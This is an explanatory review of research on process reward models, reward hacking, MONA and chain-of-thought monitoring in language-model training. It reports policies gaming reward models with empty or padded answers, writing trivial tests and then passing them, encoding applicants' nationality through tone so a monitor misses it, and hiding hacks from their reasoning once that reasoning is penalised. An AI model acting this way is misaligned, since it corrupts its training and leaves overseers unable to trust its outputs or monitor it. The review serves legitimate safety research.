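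Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, then used it to train Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. When they used the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the main model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score, training was stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training with a verifiable reward alone. On one of the benchmarks, training with the minimum also reached the same accuracy as the verifiable reward in about 30% as many training steps.

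Around step 270 the policy hacked the minimum too. It began to answer maths problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, and it finds no mathematical error in a polite remark. Every run that relied only on the PRM ended in hacking.

Cheng and colleagues then added a verifiable reward on a tenth of the problems. The same policy trained stably and averaged 53.3%, five points more than with the verifiable reward alone. But 4.5 of those five points come from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. A second policy, which started from a general model rather than a maths model, gained 3.8 points spread over four of the five benchmarks, which is better evidence of a real benefit.

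The verifiable reward could also be exploited. In a run with double weight on the step scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The program marked them correct, and the PRM failed to penalise the repetition, which its training data hadn't included. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to answers with obvious repetition, but the policy began to produce forms of repetition that their detector missed.

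### High scores on problems the policy can't solve

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on much harder problems, from the 2024 AIME competition. The only reward was the score from a PRM, and they ran the training with two different PRMs. Skywork's PRM, the smaller of the two, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score for the last step. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which had done well on ProcessBench, looks for the first mistake, so they used its lowest step score.

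With the Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the policy's accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Similar stock phrases fool judges that grade whole answers, but here the PRM was arguably scoring correctly, since the sentence contains no mistake. The problem was that the reward depended only on whether the PRM found mistakes.

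Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork PRM had been rewarding by rewording, without changing the mathematics, the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, rewording should hardly affect them.

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| The trained policy's solutions, reworded | 0.472 |

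Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style. In their separate tests, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores a larger Skywork PRM gave by only 0.02 on average, which supports their interpretation.

The other 57% of the gain may not reflect better reasoning, because a reworded solution keeps its length, number of steps and choice of what to calculate, and a policy can exploit any of these. Accuracy is so close to zero that there is little sign this part of the gain reflects anything useful.

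The low accuracy is weak evidence against PRMs, because the policy could barely solve these problems to begin with. In a later study, the same model solved between 0% and 3.3% of the 2024 AIME problems after training with various rewards, including a verifiable reward alone, so a better reward might not have raised accuracy much here. The rising score is still clear evidence of hacking, but measuring how much learning the PRM prevented would require problems that the policy can sometimes solve.

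Tiwari and colleagues also searched for added text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. This worked well on the smallest PRM but much less well, or not at all, on the two larger ones. In another test, they paired solutions with the wrong questions. According to the main text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalised these mismatches while the Qwen PRM largely missed them, but the appendix reports a larger average drop in score for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). Until someone resolves this discrepancy, developers shouldn't use that test to choose between the two PRMs.

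### One good step and then nothing

Gadetsky and colleagues used Cheng and colleagues' method to train policies against two PRMs, their own unsupervised one and a matching one trained on human labels. One 7-billion-parameter maths policy hacked the human-label PRM within 50 training steps, and a smaller policy hacked it after several hundred. All the policies trained against that PRM ended up writing empty or nearly empty replies, which received a reward of about 0.65.

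The two maths policies trained against the unsupervised PRM alone completed all 532 training steps without any sign of hacking, so Cheng and colleagues' claim that hacking is inevitable may be too strong. Averaged over three maths benchmarks, the two policies scored 4.1 and 1.7 points higher than policies trained with a verifiable reward.

A third policy, which started from a general model, did hack the unsupervised PRM after about 100 training steps. It learned to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked for the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7| = 3$, it wrote that $2n-7$ must equal either 3 or −3 and went no further. The PRM scored this 0.99. A human marker would probably call the step correct too, so a better error detector wouldn't necessarily have prevented the hack.

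Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM to find out why the first two failed so differently. They used the same method as for the supervised twin, but with labels from the unsupervised PRM. The policy again avoided empty replies, and instead wrote its entire solution as one long step. The kind of hack that appears therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. A complete solution in one step is far less harmful than an empty reply, but it leaves the PRM with no separate steps to score.

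Adding a verifiable reward on a tenth of the problems didn't reliably help in these experiments. Every policy trained against the supervised twin still hacked it, and one did so earlier than without the added reward. This conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' more encouraging result.

A simple calculation suggests why a tenth may be too little. Let $q$ be the share of problems with a final-answer check worth one point, $p$ the chance that a real attempt is right, and $g$ the amount by which an empty reply outscores a real attempt on the PRM. If the code adds the two rewards together, real attempts earn more on average only when

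$$qp > g.$$

With a check on 10% of problems and an accuracy of 50%, an empty reply wins if the PRM scores it more than 0.05 above a real attempt. In the example at the start of this section, the gap was 0.1. With a check on every problem, the gap would have to exceed 0.5. The threshold falls with accuracy, so a check on a few problems protects least when the problems are hard. (The calculation ignores how the algorithm rescales rewards.)

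### DeepSeek's objections and an answer to them

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model, R1, but gave up on them. As Cheng and colleagues note, its January 2025 paper lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. One reader's notes on the paper, *DeepSeek R1 Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons: a developer has to define what a step is, labelling steps is hard, and policies hack the PRM. Policies can also hack learned models that score whole answers, so DeepSeek avoided those models for R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

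A month later, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposed PRIME, a method that addresses all three objections. It scores tokens instead of steps, needs no labels beyond a check of the final result, and keeps retraining the PRM as the policy changes.

PRIME's PRM is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. Its score for a whole answer $y$ is

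$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_\phi(y)$ is the probability that the PRM assigns to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is 0.05. Training pushes this score up for right answers and down for wrong ones. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score splits into a separate score for each token:

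$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

If the PRM gives a token a probability of 60% and the original model gave it 30%, the token scores 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the PRM gives it only 10%, the token scores −0.055.

One training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and a program checks them.
2. The code discards prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
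3. The PRM trains on the remaining answers and their results.
4. Each token's advantage combines the PRM's scores from that token onwards with the result of the final check, each measured against the other answers to the same prompt.
5. The policy trains on these advantages.

After 240 steps, a policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained on final results alone. The 15.1-point gain reported in the abstract is the finished model's improvement over its starting point, so it includes what training on final results alone would have achieved. Each step took 28% longer with PRIME, but the policy needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, which roughly halved the total time.

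Cui and colleagues also tested whether retraining the PRM matters. They trained one PRM on 500,000 extra examples before the run and left it fixed. At first it distinguished right answers from wrong ones accurately, but it got steadily worse as the policy's answers became less like the PRM's training data. PRMs that kept training on the policy's answers became more accurate. A PRM that started as a plain copy of the policy worked better than the one trained on the extra examples, even when both kept training during the run.

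A PRIME score measures how much more common a token is in right answers than in the original model's output, not whether a step is valid. Like *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, it depends on outcomes, so it loses much of the same safety benefit.

The size of PRIME's advantage is also uncertain. The finished PRIME model scored 48.9% on Cheng and colleagues' five maths benchmarks, while their own policy, trained only on final answers, scored 48.3%. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a well-tuned run without step scores can nearly match PRIME. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) says that PRIME applies only to tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes, although Cui and colleagues did reward programs by the share of tests they passed.

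### Using the PRM only when every rollout fails

PRIME applies step scores to every prompt it keeps. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses them only where a final-answer check gives the policy nothing to learn from. If a prompt has both right and wrong rollouts, training is ordinary GRPO. If all the rollouts are wrong, the PRM supplies the advantages instead.

Prompts on which every rollout fails are common. After one pass through the MATH training problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy still produced no correct rollout on 39.9% of them. On a harder set, the figure was 78.2%.

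For each step of a failed rollout, VeriGate adds up the PRM's scores from that step to the end. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all the steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. A step that leads to a better continuation than average gets a positive advantage, even though the answer is wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of about 20% for a small policy and 12% for a larger one. These are averages of relative gains, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on one small benchmark counts as an 84% gain. The average gains in percentage points were 3.0 for the small policy and 1.6 for the larger one.

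| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Final answers only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Final answers only, a revised GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, on every prompt | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every rollout fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages, on every prompt | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups raised the simple product reward from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate's more careful way of crediting steps added only about a point. VeriGate also beat the revised form of GRPO, which uses no step scores, by 1.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

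Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages don't change if a trick raises or rescales every sum in a group equally. This rules out hacks that affect the whole group equally, but not padding in a single rollout. For each step, VeriGate adds up later scores, much as Cheng and colleagues did in the runs that collapsed. Suppose the two rollouts from the opening example form a group and both end in wrong answers. The first empty step has a sum of 9.0, the first real step has 2.4, and the average over all 13 steps is 4.2. Training would reinforce the opening of the padded rollout and discourage all of the real one. The PRM no longer affects a prompt once any rollout succeeds, but it keeps rewarding padding on prompts that the policy never solves.

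Scores from a second PRM provide some evidence that VeriGate reduces hacking. On very hard problems, a policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the PRM used to train it but only 0.03 from *Math-Shepherd*'s. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its score depended much less on which PRM graded it. Agrawal and colleagues also take this as a sign of better reasoning, although both policies answered correctly less than 2% of the time.

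### Where step scores earn their cost

For maths problems that the policy sometimes solves, checking the final answer takes little compute and already works well. Step scores may still shorten training enough to justify their use, as they did in Cui and colleagues' runs, but they improve accuracy by a few points at most, and some of the gains may be due to chance.

Agrawal and colleagues trained a small policy on 2,969 problems that it never solved. It scored 20.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark when trained with final answers alone and 35.0% with VeriGate. But the same policy reached 39.8% when it trained on the full set of problems with final answers alone, so a developer who has easier problems available should probably start with those.

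Step scores are better suited to long tasks with many actions, because success is rare and a failed attempt may contain much useful work. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate a phone. When an agent completes a task, a language model reads the record and lists the milestones, such as clicking the search button. Later attempts earn credit for reaching these milestones in order. If an agent finds a better route, the language model updates the list.

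In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra credit, so pointless taps don't. In a failed attempt, every step earns a share of credit that depends on how many milestones the agent reached, and the steps that reached one earn a bonus. The weight on milestones shrinks during training, so the final result matters increasingly.

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded at 32.8% of tasks before training. Training raised this to 36.2% with a conventional process reward, 39.7% with final results alone and 44.0% with milestones. The gap between the last two is five tasks. On a second benchmark, which the agents hadn't trained on, training on final results lowered the success rate from 57.6% to 51.1%, while training with milestones raised it to 61.1%.

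Milestones from successful attempts are harder to exploit than a PRM's overall rating of a step, because they describe something that helped an agent finish the task. But an agent could still earn credit for an action that has the right description and the wrong effect, because the code decides whether the agent has reached a milestone by comparing a description of its action with the text of the milestone.

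PRIME, VeriGate and the milestone method all need a reliable check of the final result. Where none exists, using a judge instead brings back the judge's errors. Even an imperfect outcome reward can help reveal reward hacking, though. When the model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* learned to repeat identical critiques, its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the model that compared the critiques with human ones to check first for repeated arguments.

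## Approving single actions and grading written reasoning

The safety argument for process supervision holds only if a step's reward does not depend on what happens afterwards. Most training on step scores does not meet this condition.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) restored this condition for agents, which take several actions during a task. MONA, developed at Google DeepMind, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimisation is myopic because training credits each action only with the reward for that action. The approval is non-myopic because the reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or a judge.

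If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, the two methods credit the action at step $t$ with

$$G_t^{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i, \qquad G_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t^{I} + r_t^{A},$$

where $r_t^I$ is the reward for the immediate result and $r_t^A$ is the overseer's approval. In practice, the developer cuts each finished rollout into single steps, and the training algorithm treats every step as a separate short task.

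MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one that earns the reward. These hacks can be hard to spot because each action may look harmless and an early action can weaken the checks on later ones. MONA removes the reward for setting up the hack, so nobody has to recognise it, whereas a penalty on flagged rollouts works only if a monitor recognises the hack.

### A hack in two steps

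Suppose a policy writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores the tests from 0 to 1, and the program's reward is the share of the tests it passes. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval of the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average reward for the program that follows | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for the tests in ordinary training | 1.5 | 1.8 |
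| Credit for the tests in MONA | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training reinforces writing trivial tests because they make it easy to write a program that passes in the next step. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests depends only on the overseer's approval, so training favours thorough tests. The policy still learns to write programs that pass, but it gets no extra reward for making the tests easier beforehand.

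The overseer doesn't have to realise that trivial tests make cheating possible. If it approved both kinds of test equally, at 0.8, ordinary training would still favour the trivial ones, by 1.8 to 1.4, while MONA would favour neither. But if the overseer preferred trivial tests, perhaps because they are easier to read, MONA would teach the policy to write them.

The MONA policy earns 1.5 in total and the ordinary policy earns 1.8, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would choose the policy that cheats.

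### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues ran this example as an experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. In this experiment and the two that follow, ordinary training and MONA used the same reward at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The policy had to write ten tests and then a Python function. A separate copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary policy was exploiting this gap. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA policy called Python's sorting function. Across ten random seeds, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

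The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it. Without that instruction, ordinary training still taught the model the hack, while MONA taught it nothing new because it could already solve the problems.

In the second experiment, the policy summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues created synthetic data in which the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The policy earned +1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so a policy that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

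The ordinary policy scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties because it conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a teacher's income was barely above her expenses, the summary said she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio" if she was Welsh, but warned of "very little disposable income" if she was English. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply lowered the ordinary policy's score but hardly affected the MONA policy's score, which was about 0.4.

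A mistake during the research suggests that the penalty didn't teach the policy to hide nationality. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary policy still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The main incentive to encode it came from the reward for the later decision, which MONA doesn't pass back to the summary.

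The third experiment used a simple agent on a four-by-four grid instead of a language model. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a point, so the agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with the other box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, while MONA taught it to push in one box and finish. MONA even removed the habit from an agent that began training already blocking the camera every time.

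In this experiment, the approval came from a program that already knew the intended solution. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent could do the task only if it considered rewards several steps ahead. Within a range of settings, it still succeeded without blocking the camera, but a developer would have to find that range without being able to measure the hacking.

A fourth task, in which two agents bid in auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but it did not, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

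In the two language-model tasks, the ordinary runs combined process supervision (a score for the intermediate step) with the final reward, and they still produced hacks. Scoring steps doesn't prevent this kind of hacking if earlier steps are also trained on later rewards.

### How the overseer decides what to approve

MONA protects against multi-step hacks only if the approval doesn't reintroduce the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct the approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

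| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the policy continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
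| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the resulting reward | The policy can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the policy finish in a simulator and uses the result | Approves hacks that work in the simulator |
| Lets the policy finish for real and uses the final reward | Is the same as ordinary training |

They expect that predicting an action's usefulness will often be the best compromise, and both language-model experiments used this method.

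The hack corrupts real outcomes, so basing approval on them can reward the hack, even though they may seem more objective than an opinion. In the two-step example, suppose the overseer gives the tests to a frozen copy of the policy and uses the copy's reward as approval. The copy passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones, so the trivial tests now get higher approval. Although the policy can't coordinate with its future self, it can still make the task easy for the copy.

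On the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used that decision's reward as the approval for the summary. The policy again learned to express nationality through tone, which swayed the frozen model's decisions. *MONA* therefore rules out step labels based on outcomes, such as *Math-Shepherd*'s.

### Learning the approval from examples

For most real tasks, nobody has a program that encodes the intended solution, so the developer must train a model to give approval or prompt a judge to do so. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval on the camera task.

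Heath first checked the original result using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did this, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. This check confirms only what the released data contain, because Heath did not train new agents for it.

Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to predict the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

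An agent that almost always fails has few chances to hack, so its hacking rate of zero is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have made the agent competent or taught it to exploit the classifiers. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can identify. The result shows that useful approval is hard to learn, but it doesn't show whether learned approval stays safe once the policy becomes capable.

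### What MONA gives up

MONA can't distinguish a surprising hack from a surprising good idea. If an unusual set of tests led to much better programs, the tests would get no credit for the later reward, and the policy would learn to write them only if the overseer saw their value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. A system trained on those experts' approval would probably not have learned to play it.

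A policy trained with MONA can still do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn from there, a perfectly trained MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. This is because it can choose a better action than the expert would at every step. The policy can outperform the expert, but only through improvements that the overseer can recognise.

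MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a single action. In the programming task, the policy could, without any preparation, write a program that looks up each test and returns the expected answer. It also doesn't prevent flattery, since a flattering reply earns its reward at once. Shorter steps leave less room for such hacks, but they require more approvals, and the overseer may find it harder to see what each step is for. A developer can also count rewards from a few later steps, which makes the policy more capable but allows hacks that span a few steps to return.

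A language model that approves actions is a judge, and it can be fooled into crediting empty or misleading steps, just as hacked step scorers are. Letting the policy explain an action before the overseer scores it may help the overseer understand an unfamiliar plan, but it also lets the policy learn to write persuasive explanations. MONA removes the reward for manipulating later approvals, but the policy can still be rewarded for manipulating the current one.

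In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the possible harm from hacking was limited and developers could still detect and fix most of it. That reasoning is weaker after the security incidents of 2026, but MONA still hasn't been tested on long, realistic tasks. The two language-model experiments had only two steps each, so they don't show how much ability an agent would lose on tasks with hundreds of steps.

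For current training, Farquhar and colleagues advise that if a monitor's score forms part of the reward, developers shouldn't also train each action on rewards from the whole task, unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. For example, an agent that earns money by sending malicious code might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would get no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thought it useful.

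### When the steps are the product

MONA treats everything the policy writes before its next action as part of one step. For most current models, this includes a long passage of reasoning, often called a chain of thought. A developer has to decide whether the judge should score that reasoning as well as the action.

A mathematical proof consists of its written steps, so a false step makes it worse however the model came to write that step. Rewarding valid steps and penalising false ones therefore improves the proof, as far as the judge can tell them apart.

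When a model writes a program, its written reasoning is evidence of how it produced the program, and a monitor can search that reasoning for signs of cheating. Suppose the policy writes "I'll hard-code the expected answers" and then does so. If the judge penalises the sentence, the policy can avoid the penalty by writing a program that computes the answers or by leaving the sentence out. Leaving it out is usually easier, and the policy still earns the reward for the hard-coded program.

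thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, states the resulting rule simply. Train on the model's output, and never on the signal you use to find out whether it is misbehaving.

If a model writes no reasoning other than its worked solution to a maths problem, the solution can be both the product and the evidence of how the model found the answer. Training on the steps may make the solution clearer and more accurate but also make it a less faithful record of that process. This matters less when a checker can confirm from the text alone that the solution is right.

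### Google's accidental experiment

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning but did not take fewer of them. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

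Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the same period.

If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have shown a decrease in hacking, even though unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled.

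In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. But the run that showed the fall was small and not part of any production model, and the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks at the end. The result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size in a large run.

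Penalising what the models wrote in their reasoning did not stop the hacking, and it made the hacks harder to find. Google uses this result to explain why it doesn't penalise its models' reasoning. Researchers had seen the same pattern before, including in OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, where models under strong enough pressure learned to hide their intent.

### The case for grading reasoning

In the same OpenAI work, adding a monitor of the reasoning to the reward, but optimising against it only lightly, produced agents that were more capable and better aligned. To keep that benefit, a developer would have to stop before the policy learns to hide, but that point is hard to detect because the monitor becomes less reliable as hiding begins.

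Small amounts of accidental grading may also do little damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear drop in monitors' ability to use the affected models' reasoning, though OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A reviewer at Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading reasoning because it expects that enough grading pressure would make monitoring worse.

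Differences between models may partly explain why Google saw a clear effect and OpenAI didn't. According to Cheng, Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which should make it easier for them to learn not to mention a hack. The amount of pressure may also have differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose grading reasoning for a different quality. Instead of penalising suspicious content, they reward reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information. For reasoning $C$ and output $Y$, it is

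$$I(C;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid C)}{p(Y)}\right],$$

which is high when the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. Suppose a model cheats on half its tasks. If its reasoning always reveals whether it will cheat, the reasoning carries one bit of information about cheating. If the reasoning looks the same either way, it carries none. Leaving out a planned hack therefore tends to lower the reward, whereas under Google's accidental penalty it raised the reward.

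Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Researchers had trained one to shorten its reasoning, one against a monitor, and one on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved for all three. The method needs no monitor or labels, so the policy has no particular detector to evade during training.

But informative reasoning isn't always readable. In the loan experiment, the tone of a summary carried a lot of information about the decision, yet the monitor didn't flag it. Rewarding mutual information alone could favour this kind of code, so a developer would still need to check that an independent reader can understand the reasoning.

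Developers can also overrate an ungraded chain of thought as evidence. Anthropic warned in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) that written reasoning can be an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend monitoring the chain of thought alongside other safety methods, and ask developers to consider how their training decisions might damage its monitorability.

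Avoiding direct penalties may not preserve this evidence for long. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes increased models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their ability to control what they write. The measures of both abilities are imperfect, but the results led OpenAI to expect that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

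If written reasoning is going to become weaker evidence anyway, that is a better reason to develop monitors that also examine actions and internal activations than to start grading the reasoning. A developer would lose less by grading it in that case, but the reasoning is still useful now, and a penalty can make it misleading as well as incomplete.

A developer can get clear explanations without grading the policy's reasoning. The policy can reason in text that the judge never sees, then write a separate explanation for the user, which the judge scores along with the answer. Because this explanation is written for the user and scored by the judge, a monitor shouldn't treat it as a record of how the policy reached the answer.
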